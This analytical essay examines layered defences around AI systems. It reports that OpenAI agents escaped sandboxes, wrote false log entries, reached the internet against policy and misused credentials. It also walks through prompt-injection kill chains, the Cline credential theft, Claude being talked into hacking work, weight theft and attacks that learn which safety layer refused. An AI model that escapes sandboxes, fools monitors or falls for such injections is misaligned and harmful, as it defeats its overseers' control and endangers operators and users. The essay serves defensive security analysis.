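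How far this went is in dispute. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different records. All the altered entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents couldn't hide the steps needed to set up the trick. A monitor that read everything from the start would probably have seen those steps, but one that checked only individual commands might have missed them.

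The reviewer may also share a weakness with the agents it reviews. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues, it often accepted the attacking agent's view of events uncritically. They had prompted it for research, not monitoring, and better prompts helped somewhat. Still, this behaviour suggests that OpenAI should measure how its reviewing models perform on long, persuasive transcripts before counting them as an independent layer.

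The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its missing safeguards would have detected the agents earlier, but it gives much less reason to think that people would have acted on an alert and stopped the run. OpenAI had warning signs in late May and an alert on June 27, but the activity continued after both. On July 5 it had clear evidence of an administrator-level breach, but it resumed hacking evaluations within two days. OpenAI has since told responders to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

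### Other sandbox escapes disclosed that summer

OpenAI's August publications also describe agents that got past limits elsewhere in the company's training and evaluation systems. Some of these cases involved only one failure.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw in this setup, reached the hidden copy and submitted it as its own work, and the training system rewarded the answer. Only one barrier protected the hidden copy, so the case doesn't show whether breaching that barrier would have weakened another.

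A second agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its web browser was running with full control of the machine, gave itself the same control and changed the time. This privilege escalation took two or three steps, but the browser's excessive permissions already gave the agent everything it needed.

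On May 26, agents in a training workload did use the access they gained at one step to take the next. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this workload to the July attack. The agents were allowed to read websites through a controlled service, which led them to six exposed Hugging Face credentials. They used one to set up a program on Hugging Face that relayed their requests, giving them access to the wider internet that OpenAI had not permitted. Within about 20 minutes, they had used this relay to set up a second one from another account.

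On July 9, two agents, working separately, broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines around them. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, failed, and connected through the package service instead. Breaking out may have helped it reach the internet, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. Other agents had reached the internet through the same service the day before, and OpenAI does not describe them as having escaped their sandboxes first.

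## How does one breach lead to the next around a language model?

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which started inside the company's own systems, most attackers start outside. They have four main routes from one breach to the next around a language model. They can gain access by hiding instructions in something the model reads, use the model's abilities against other barriers, steal the weights to get the model without most of its safeguards, or learn from how each layer blocks them. Hiding instructions has by far the most recorded cases.

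### Access through prompt injection

When Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, people mostly worried about someone tricking chatbots into odd replies. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that these attacks have since come to resemble malicious software. It adapts Lockheed's seven-stage model of cyberattacks to them and reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows how many of the 36 reached each stage, according to the paper's list.

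| Stage | What happens | What it yields | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions reach the model, for example through a web page, an email or a calendar invitation | Influence over a model that can't reliably tell its user's instructions from an outsider's | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model to do something its training or its operator forbids | Abilities that the model had but withheld | 33 |
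| Reconnaissance | The model looks up which files, tools and other agents it can reach | A plan that suits an application the attacker may never have seen | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions stay in a mailbox, a document or the model's long-term memory | A foothold that outlasts the conversation | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls | The ability to change the attack while it is running | 2 |
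| Lateral movement | The instructions spread to other agents, applications or users | More victims, and permissions that the first application lacked | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The model leaks data, sends money or runs the attacker's code | The attacker's goal, or the start of an ordinary network intrusion | 36 |

In an attack on a language model, reconnaissance comes after the first breach because the attacker uses the injected prompt to do it from inside, whereas in Lockheed's kill chain the intruder researches the target before breaking in. Attackers can also skip or merge stages. The strictest dependence is that of command and control on persistence, since an attacker can't keep sending instructions to a model that hasn't retained the first ones.

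Some of the later steps require little from the attacker. In one demonstration against Google's assistant, researchers put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. After the victim asked about upcoming meetings and then made an ordinary remark, the assistant followed the instruction and opened a video call that streamed the victim to the attacker. The researchers needed no flaw in the video program, because the phone already allowed the assistant to open other applications.

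The paper's abstract gives a count of at least 21 attacks that span four or more stages, while its introduction gives at least 15. The paper lists 22, of which 13 reached four stages and nine reached five. Fifteen of the 22 date from 2025 and January 2026, which matches the introduction's count, and the other seven date from 2024.

These counts overstate the number of barriers that attackers had to defeat. Brodt and colleagues treat an attack as persistent if the poisoned email or document stays where the assistant might retrieve it again. Nine of the persistent attacks are of this kind, and the attacker did nothing extra to reach that stage. If these nine didn't count as persistent, the number of attacks spanning four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. Similarly, a single injected prompt often achieves both initial access and privilege escalation, so an attack that spans those two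 stages may have defeated only one layer of defense.

Brodt and colleagues also describe the chains as growing steadily longer. None of the three attacks from 2023 spanned four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. Most of the increase therefore comes from comparing later attacks with three early ones, which took place when assistants had fewer tools and permissions to exploit. Most of the 36 attacks are demonstrations that security researchers published because they worked, so the review can't show how often an injection gets in and then goes no further, a gap it shares with the reports on network intrusions.

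The review is more informative about where defenders have concentrated their effort. It found many protections against the first two stages, three each against command and control and lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. In a shorter essay with the same title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, and that defenders should assume the first stage will succeed. On that assumption, how often the first layer fails on its own hardly matters for planning, because almost all the protection has to come from later layers that can stop an attacker whose instructions the model is already following.

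### From a bug report to a publishing credential

A real incident from early 2026 went further than most of the demonstrations. Cline makes an AI coding assistant that programmers install on their computers. In December 2025, the company set up a language model to sort bug reports filed on its public page on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the model could run commands on the machine handling the reports. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this amounted to letting every GitHub user do the same.

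An attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report's title and get the model to run the attacker's code. The code could do little by itself, because it ran on a temporary machine that could read Cline's software and edit bug reports but couldn't change the software. However, the machine shared a store of reusable files with a separate job that built and published new versions every night. By planting files in that store, the attacker could get the nightly job to run their code too, and that job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

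The first machine's permissions didn't let it alter the software, and a tester who checked would have correctly reported that. The nightly job took no bug reports from strangers, so it would probably also have looked safe from outside, but the shared store connected it to the first machine.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on January 1. The company did nothing until Khan published the findings on February 9, then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. For one credential, staff deleted the wrong token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one, which still worked. Eight days later, somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's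 *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because Cline found no other changes to the program and OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but the same token could have been used to distribute much more harmful software.

As with the signing key at OpenAI, fixing the flaw did not take away what the attacker had gained through it. The theft may also have happened well before Khan's findings were public. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted bug report from January 28 that contained an injected instruction. Whoever filed it had apparently copied the method from a test page that Khan had left public. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably demonstrating the flaw rather than running a criminal campaign. The attacker's scripts had disappeared, so the link between the January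 report and the token used in February is partly inferred, although it matches the path that Cline describes.

The same breach did not give the attacker access to Cline's plugin for the JetBrains code editors. Cline kept the plugin in a separate repository with separate credentials, and the vulnerable jobs had access to neither. Cline's two credentials for publishing to other editors were exposed, but staff replaced them correctly in February, and Cline found no unauthorised versions published for those editors.

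The language model mattered only at the beginning of the seven stages. The instruction looked like an ordinary setup step, so the attacker may not have had to overcome any refusal. Once the attacker's code was running, the remaining steps used methods that predate language models. Brodt and colleagues anticipate this, noting that running code can start a second, conventional kill chain. A better-trained model might have ignored the instruction, but it could not have protected the nightly job from an attacker who got in some other way.

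A demonstration from October 2026 needed fewer steps. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, attacked Amazon's platform for running companies' AI agents, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). The researchers injected a prompt into one publicly accessible agent and obtained its temporary cloud credentials. By default, those credentials allowed reading, changing and deleting every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could then read private conversations and alter the other agents' long-term memories. Protecting those other agents against injection would not have prevented this, because the attacker no longer needed to inject anything into them.

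Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals have also begun developing tools to attack AI agents through hidden instructions.

### A model put to work on the next barrier

Prompt injection usually gives an attacker the permissions of somebody else's agent. An attacker can also gain capability by using an ordinary account with an AI company, getting past the model's refusals, and having the model do skilled work in attacks on other targets.

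Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

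The first barrier was Claude's training to refuse. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences, and its software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Once Claude complied, it mapped the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, and collected credentials. It then tried the credentials on other systems to work out which systems each one opened. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

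Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so its main gains were probably speed and the ability to attack many organisations at once. Nobody knows how many of the successful intrusions the group would have managed without Claude, so nobody can say how much the first breach weakened the later barriers.

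Claude was also unreliable, so the operators had to check everything it produced. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries.

Some security specialists doubted the whole account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that it was marketing, and quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get from these models what nobody else could. The false cover story and the small tasks partly answer his objection. But Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the number and speed of requests, and its report named no victims and included no technical traces that outsiders could check. The figure also measures the share of tactical work rather than the share of skill, and choosing a target may take a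 person ten minutes but matter more than hours of scanning.

Since then, evidence from outside Anthropic has made the general claim more credible. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong in June 2026 that held victims' source code and the operators' logs. The attackers had used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to reason about getting past defences, adapt attack code and write phishing pages. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials from companies in under six hours. Neither case confirms the 80–90% figure, but it's now hard to dispute that attackers use models during intrusions as well as to prepare for them.

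This may still be uncommon. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking activity in the year to March 2026. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) reports that 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The sample is not representative. It includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to assess thoroughly, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*.

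Models may also change who can carry out such attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published in September 2026, argues that AI "has removed the skill advantage" of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals, in the words of the security news site CyberScoop. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved the company's strongest models, so weaker ones were apparently enough for the rest.

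If that argument is right, attacker selection will matter less, but defenders could still be worse off. Suppose AI gave everyone in the invented crowd of 10,000 attackers the same 82% chance of passing each layer that the able ones have. Passing the first layer would then no longer indicate that an attacker was unusually able, and multiplying the three failure rates would give the correct chance of passing all three layers. That chance would be 55%, ten times the figure for the original crowd.

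In the 2025 campaign, getting past the model's refusals gave the group no direct help against Anthropic's account monitoring, and heavy use of the model made the group easier to notice. At its peak, the group was sending several requests a second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company spent the next ten days investigating and closed accounts as it found them. This was too late for the organisations already breached, and there are signs that the group had passed its access to them on to other teams. But the group could no longer use Claude through the closed accounts, because Claude ran on Anthropic's machines.

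### Stolen weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights and runs them on private machines escapes several safeguards at once, because none of them is part of the weights. The filters that read requests and answers are separate programs, and requests pass through them only because the developer's servers send them there. Account monitoring depends on the developer's records of who asked what. A ban closes an account on the developer's service, so it can't take the model away from someone who has the weights.

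The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's Fable model has a safeguard that passes hacking questions it detects to a less capable model, and that the company keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to look for misuse. If both measures operate on Anthropic's servers, as they appear to, a stolen copy of Fable run elsewhere would answer the hacking questions itself, and Anthropic would have no queries to examine.

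If refusal training, an input filter, an output filter and account monitoring each missed one harmful request in ten, independently of the others, a customer would get one harmful request in 10,000 past all four. Someone who stole the model would face only the refusal training and get one in ten past it. Improving the filters tenfold would make the customer's task much harder but wouldn't affect the thief. This is an extreme form of causal dependence, because the theft lets the thief run the model without the filters or monitoring.

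Refusal training survives the theft because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, but the thief can retrain the model to remove it. Even without retraining, the thief can try as many prompts as they like with nobody watching. On the injection benchmark described earlier, attackers succeeded far more often with 100 attempts than with one. A developer monitoring the model might well notice an attacker by the hundredth attempt, but a thief running a stolen copy avoids that monitoring.

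A second safeguard inside the model is a gap in its training data, if the developer left out certain dangerous material. This is probably harder to undo than a refusal, because the thief has to find the missing material and train the stolen model on it, but a thief who already has the material can try. The sandbox around an agent offers no protection once the model is stolen, because the thief decides what the agent can reach.

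The thief also needs suitable hardware and the skill to use it. Running a very large model takes expensive equipment, which is a bigger obstacle for a lone criminal than for a government.

The security of the weights therefore has to provide most of the protection that normally comes from several layers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, catalogues 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. A thief needs only one of these attacks to succeed, and most of them have nothing to do with how the model answers questions. A developer that publishes figures only for its filters and refusals is therefore reporting the risk from its customers but not the risk of theft.

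The case for this route depends mainly on where each safeguard runs, and that part is well supported. It is much less certain how likely a theft is and how much harm a particular thief could do.

Distillation is another, slower way to get a model outside its developer's control. Someone asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports accusations that the labs did this through fake accounts and networks that disguised where the requests came from. The only misuse case in Anthropic's September report that involved its strongest models was also illicit distillation.

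Distillation uses a model's answers to train an imitation without copying the weights, and whoever trains the imitation chooses which safeguards to include. Unlike someone who steals the weights, the copier has to get past the developer's safeguards while collecting the answers. Account monitoring may therefore stop the copying, and a ban can leave the copier with an incomplete set of answers. Once the imitation is finished, the developer has no more control over it than over stolen weights.

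### Learning which layer refused

An attacker can also gain only information, without a credential or control of anything. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that when attackers could tell which layer had refused, a staged attack on a research pipeline succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for the best ordinary attack.

The pipeline used small, openly available models, so the figure doesn't carry over to the larger systems that companies run. But McKenzie and colleagues set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most products could tolerate, and the staged attack still worked. The condition about refusals was realistic. They report that the public interface to one commercial model, Claude Opus 4, revealed the same information at the time.

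That information doesn't explain the whole gap between 0% and 71%, because the two attacks also used different methods. The staged attack was built to get past a series of safeguards, while the ordinary attack made no attempt to adapt to them. A randomised test like the one described earlier, where the attacker's gain is knowing which safeguard produced each refusal, would separate the effect of the information from that of the method. It would also show how much a developer would gain from refusals that don't reveal their source.

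## When are more layers still worth having?

In the stolen-password example, the third layer failed 80% of the time against attackers who had breached the first two, yet it still cut successful attacks from 40 in a thousand to 32. An extra layer can therefore be worth having even if it does much worse than its tester expected. Its value depends on how much effort attackers need to get past it, and on whether it gives them something new to use.

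### An attacker who weakens while advancing

Armies developed defence in depth for enemies who lose strength as they advance. The defender gives up ground, and the attacker has to supply troops over a growing distance, leave some behind to hold what they have taken, and fight through one prepared line after another. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army wore down a German offensive in this way and then counter-attacked. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz had described the principle more than a century earlier, in the chapter of *On War* called *Culminating Point of the Attack*. He wrote that most attacks reach a point where the remaining forces can only just defend themselves, and that an attacker who goes further risks a counter-blow more violent than the original attack.

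Small (2011), in *Defense in Depth: An Impractical Strategy for a Cyber World*, argued that this reasoning fails on computer networks. An intruder is just as dangerous from far away as from nearby. Companies can't legally counter-attack, so an intruder they throw out tries again. Small also pointed to the growing number of break-ins at organisations that used layers. That evidence is weak, because the number of attackers and targets was growing too, and nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without the layers.

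Intruders who collect credentials fit the military picture even less, because they get stronger as they advance. This is common on networks, but Clausewitz considered it an exception in war. He wrote that an attacker's superiority may increase during an attack, though "in most cases it diminishes".

Digital attackers weaken when a step uses up something they can't copy. An attacker who exploits an unknown software flaw risks revealing it, and may be unable to use it anywhere once the manufacturer fixes it. Someone misusing a chatbot may run out of accounts as the company closes them. AI agents have limited computing time, and the attack on Hugging Face slowed when many of the agents stopped running. But stolen credentials aren't used up, so the remaining agents could continue the attack with them.

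### One detection can be enough

Security specialists often describe a defender's dilemma, in which the defender has to protect everything because an intruder needs only one way in. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) replied that intruders have a dilemma too, because a defender who detects a single sign of them can start to respond. An intruder who spreads to more machines leaves more signs and is easier to notice.

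Both dilemmas are real, because an intruder can choose among many ways in but then usually has to complete several steps in a row, as in Lockheed's kill chain. Each added layer that requires another step gives the defender another chance to notice the intruder.

Suppose an attack takes five steps and the defender has an independent 30% chance of detecting each one. The attacker then has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of completing all five undetected. With ten steps, that chance falls to 3%. A safeguard that attackers always defeat eventually can therefore still be useful, if defeating it takes effort that the defender might detect.

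If the second breach lets the attacker switch off logging for the remaining steps, only the first two steps can give the attacker away, so 0.7², or 49%, of attacks go unseen. Lengthening the attack from five steps to ten makes no difference, because the defender sees none of the extra steps. Causal dependence can therefore weaken detection as well as blocking.

Differences between attackers have a similar effect. If the defender detects each step 55% of the time for the clumsy half of attackers and 5% of the time for the careful half, the average is still 30%. But about 40% of attacks now go unseen, nearly all of them by careful attackers, even though nobody has tampered with the logs.

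Logs are often missing when investigators need them. Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases* describes an earlier set of investigations by the security company Sophos. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of the cases with missing logs, or about a third of all the cases studied. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, found that missing logs were usually just unavailable rather than disabled or wiped. Cases in which the victim hadn't kept logs long enough had doubled, largely because some firewalls keep them for only seven days or even 24 hours by default. Attackers typically went undetected for three days, so a firewall that kept logs for 24 hours would often have lost all record of the first breach by the time anyone looked.

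Detection also has to come before the harm. In Sophos's cases of data theft, attackers typically took the data about 79 hours after the attack began, and victims detected the attack less than two hours later, so a slightly earlier alarm might have prevented the theft. These figures leave out attacks that defenders stopped before any data was taken, so they understate what detection achieves. Somebody also has to act on the alarm. A monitoring tool flagged OpenAI's agents on June 27, 2026, but the run continued for another week.

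### Layers against millions of attackers

AI could let attackers make far more attempts than human intruders can. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asked how many layers a defender would need in response. Copies of the same worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, so sending more adds little, but Lohn considered what would happen if AI made every attempt different.

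The simplest version of the model has N attacks and n layers, and each layer fails against each attack with probability p. It assumes that all the layers and all the attacks are independent. One attack gets past every layer with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When success is rare, the risk L is close to N × pⁿ, so each added layer multiplies it by p, while each added attacker increases it only by pⁿ. If each layer fails 10% of the time, adding one layer offsets a tenfold increase in attackers.

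Lohn's own example uses much weaker layers, which fail 43% of the time. Ten of them keep the chance of any breach by five attackers to one in a thousand. The defender would need 27 to do the same against five million attackers. Lohn's main finding is that a modest number of extra layers can offset exponential growth in attackers, which is a point in favour of layering. But 27 is a lot for an AI system that has perhaps eight kinds of layer, and the calculation holds only if all 27 are independent.

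Lohn's earlier paper, *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019), includes a factor for layers that tend to fail together. If that factor is two, a layer that fails 43% of the time on its own fails 86% of the time once the earlier layers have failed. Offsetting a tenfold increase in attackers then takes about 15 more layers, compared with fewer than three if the layers fail independently. The exponential advantage remains as long as the conditional failure rate stays well below 100%, but it can require too many layers to be practical.

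Attacker selection is a more serious problem for the model. Lohn gives every layer the same average failure rate and notes that this is cautious, since a mix of strong and weak layers with the same average would let fewer attacks through. Averaging over attackers, however, makes the formula underestimate breaches. In the invented crowd of 10,000, attackers have an average 10% chance of passing each layer, so the formula gives ten layers a one-in-a-million chance of any breach. But about 137 of the 1,000 able attackers would get past all ten, and it would take 35 layers to bring the expected number of successful attackers below one.

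According to Lohn's earlier paper, attackers who resemble each other are likely to fail at the same layer, which makes a large crowd of them less dangerous than its size suggests. But when one of them succeeds, many of the others probably will too.

### What changes when attackers learn and share

The 2025 paper also considers attackers who learn. Once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices. Breaking all n layers then takes an average of

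n × (1 − p) / p

failed attempts. This grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so layers alone no longer give exponential protection. Detection has to supply it, because each attempt is a chance to catch the attacker, and Lohn assumes that catching one leads the defender to repair everything that attacker broke.

In Lohn's example, 15 layers each fail 5% of the time, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. An attacker fails an average of 285 times before getting through. Lohn calculates that 100,000 attackers would have less than a 5% chance of at least one undetected success. This is far too optimistic, because Lohn uses the average number of attempts for every attacker. Some attackers get lucky and need far fewer, which makes them the most likely to go undetected. Accounting for luck raises the chance of an undetected success to about 99%. The defender can bring it below 5% with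 about 22 layers, seven more than in the example, so Lohn's main finding still holds.

Sharing between attackers is a bigger problem. Lohn leaves it out, arguing that attackers would hesitate to share widely in case defenders listened in and fixed the broken layers. If a layer broken by one attacker stayed broken for all of them, the 285 attempts would be enough for the whole population of 100,000. A sixteenth layer would add only 19 attempts, which a group that large could make almost at once.

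Whether sharing helps that much depends on what the defender does after an alarm. At a 5% detection rate, 285 attempts would set off about 14 alarms. If each one led to a fast and complete repair, the group would have to start over each time and would gain little from sharing. If responders only removed the attacker they had caught, everyone else would keep what that attacker had found. OpenAI's repair of its package service in July 2026 was somewhere between these two cases, and its agents shared without hesitation. Human criminals have more reason to be careful, though some sell access to each other.

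Lohn also models layers that only slow attackers down. If attack and detection both become ten times faster, the chance of catching any one attack stays the same. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't, defenders need twice as many layers. An attacker who gets a password speeds up in this way, because logging in takes seconds while finding a flaw may take days.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

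Defenders have limited budgets, so adding a layer may mean giving up a better one. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, OscarD (2025) argues that people praise layering without considering this tradeoff. A sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For instance, no number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs would stop government hackers who know of unpublished flaws. Against such an attacker, the budget would be better spent on one very secure layer.

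Lohn's 2019 paper offers a way to compare the options. Its simplest version assumes that halving a layer's failure rate doubles the layer's price, so the same budget can buy any of the three sets of layers below. In the last column, every layer after the first fails twice as often as it would alone.

| What the budget buys | All fail, if the layers are independent | All fail, if later layers fail twice as often |
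|---|---|---|
| One layer that fails 4% of the time | 4% | 4% |
| Five layers that each fail 20% of the time | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Ten layers that each fail 40% of the time | 0.01% | 5.4% |

If the layers are independent, ten weak ones are best. If breaching one layer helps an attacker past the next, the ten weak layers become the worst choice, as OscarD would predict, but five middling layers still do much better than one strong one. The single strong layer is best only when the dependence is even stronger. OscarD's example, a government that can pass all the weaker layers at will, is the extreme case.

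The price rule is a guess, and real safeguards aren't priced so neatly. OscarD observes that a single layer may be better with a very small budget, because one researcher split between several projects might finish none of them. Several layers are better with a larger budget, since extra money spent on any one layer eventually buys less. Different layers can also use people with different skills, and some dangers may need their own layer.

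Commenters disagreed partly over what defence in depth means. One compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank, which nobody would call defence in depth. Another, with a safety engineering background, had never heard it presented as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. For that commenter, the Swiss cheese model shows that even an excellent barrier can fail, so it needs a second excellent one behind it. OscarD replied that this would be ideal but resources are limited. One comment links to the STACK study, whose summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, still calls layered defences valuable.

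The safety engineer's objection is a good one where a strong layer already exists, because the only question then is whether to add another. For the most capable AI systems, there may be no strong layer available. OscarD would much prefer one simple, checkable argument that a superhuman AI is safe to many weaker arguments, but concedes that simple, checkable arguments are hard to find and that any of them might contain an unnoticed mistake. A more practical worry in the post is that researchers may find the central problem so hard that they build small layers and never attempt it.

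### When the safeguard is the way in

A safeguard is usually software, and it often needs broad permissions to do its job. A scanner, for example, has to read whatever it scans. An attacker who takes control of the scanner may get the same permissions, on a system that would be harder to reach without the scanner.

This happened to the European Commission in March 2026. The Commission used Trivy, Aqua Security's free program for finding known vulnerabilities in software. Attackers who still had access from an earlier incident added credential-stealing code to Trivy's official releases. Microsoft (2026) reports that Aqua had not fully dealt with that incident, and Aqua Security (2026) describes its early containment as incomplete.

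CERT-EU (2026), the security service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Commission had received the altered scanner through its normal software updates. On March 19, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account. They used it to search for more credentials with TruffleHog, a tool that defenders also use to find exposed secrets, and created another key to make themselves harder to detect. The stolen data, about 92 gigabytes when compressed, included names, email addresses and some email content. It related to websites run for 42 of the Commission's own clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. A criminal group published the data on March 28.

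The Commission's later safeguards limited the damage. On March 24, its security staff received alerts about suspicious use of the account and unusually heavy network traffic, and they shut off the stolen key the next day. The key would have let the attackers move into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they did. Bejtlich's argument was right about this larger intrusion, but it didn't hold for the first theft, which had already happened by the time staff shut off the key.

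The campaign had other targets besides the Commission. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), a government advisory, reports that the campaign began with Trivy and went on to other open-source projects.

The Commission may still have been right to use a scanner. Trivy may well have found flaws that other attackers would have exploited, though nobody has counted them, and CERT-EU still recommends regular scanning. But the incident shows that a safeguard's test results leave out part of its effect on security. Even a perfect score for finding vulnerabilities would not have measured what an attacker could reach through the scanner.

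### When an added layer helps, does nothing or does harm

An added layer can also weaken existing ones. Wolff (2016) argues in *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems* that enthusiasm for defence in depth has encouraged organisations to keep buying defences without considering how they interact.

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards, too, could make a nuclear plant less secure. One of them might be working for the attackers, each might leave the watching to the others, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of these three concerns. Similarly, a person who approves an AI agent's actions might review them less carefully because a filter has already checked them.

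How much this effect matters depends on its strength, which reasoning alone can't establish. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that if each extra guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective and stays there. More guards might even make each one braver, since guards who expect to lose may run away. Bunn recommended mock attacks to find out which model is closer to the truth.

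These effects fit into a simple calculation. Let R be the chance that all the existing layers fail in a given year, and c the new layer's conditional failure rate once they have. Let a be the small chance that attackers use the new layer itself as a way around the others. If the new layer doesn't change how well the existing ones work, the risk after adding it is about

R × c + a

The layer lowers the risk only if a is smaller than R × (1 − c). It helps most when the attacker's earlier gains are of little use against it, which keeps c low, and when it has few permissions worth stealing, which keeps a low. A layer that blocks nothing can still lower c if it raises an alarm that leads someone to stop the attack in time.

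If c is close to 100%, the layer does almost nothing. Examples are a second network barrier that accepts the same stolen password and a filter that misses the same attacks as the existing one. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* reports that the testing company NSS found strong overlap in what different kinds of security product let through.

A new layer raises the risk if a, the chance that attackers use it as a way in, is larger than the reduction in risk it brings. Suppose the existing layers have a 1% chance of all failing in a year, and a new scanner would stop half of the attacks that got past them. The scanner is worth adding if attackers have less than a 0.5% chance of using it as a way in that year. If installing it made staff careless enough to double the original 1%, the benefit would disappear even if nobody attacked the scanner.

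The limit gets stricter as the existing protection improves. If the other layers had only a 0.01% chance of all failing, the same scanner's chance of becoming a way in would have to be below 0.005%. A scanner with broad permissions that makes a poorly protected company safer can therefore make a well-protected one less safe.

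## How can layers be built so that a breach yields little?

To keep one breach from helping with the next, a defender first has to work out what each breach would give an attacker. Security engineers do this with attack graphs. In a simple form, each point stands for a permission the attacker holds, such as running programs on a web server, and each arrow for a step that the permission allows. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), which presents a design for AI agents that test networks for weaknesses, traces the idea to Phillips and Swiler. Later researchers wrote programs that draw the graphs automatically.

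Suppose two layers each have a stand-alone failure rate of 10%. Then 10% of attackers get past the first layer, and half of those find a credential that the second layer accepts. Attackers with the credential get past the second layer 90% of the time, and those without it get past 10% of the time.

Of 1,000 attackers, 100 get past the first layer. Fifty of them find the credential, and 45 of those get past the second layer. Only five of the other 50 do. Both layers therefore fail 5% of the time, compared with the 1% that multiplication gives. A defender who wants to lower the 5% could change several things:

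| Change | Attackers who find the credential | Second layer fails without it | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Halve the second layer's stand-alone failure rate | 50% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Halve the first layer's failure rate | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Make the credential much harder to find | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |

Strengthening the second layer hardly helps, because 45 of the 50 successful attackers hold the credential and never face the part that improved. But a tester who measured that layer from outside would report that it had become twice as good.

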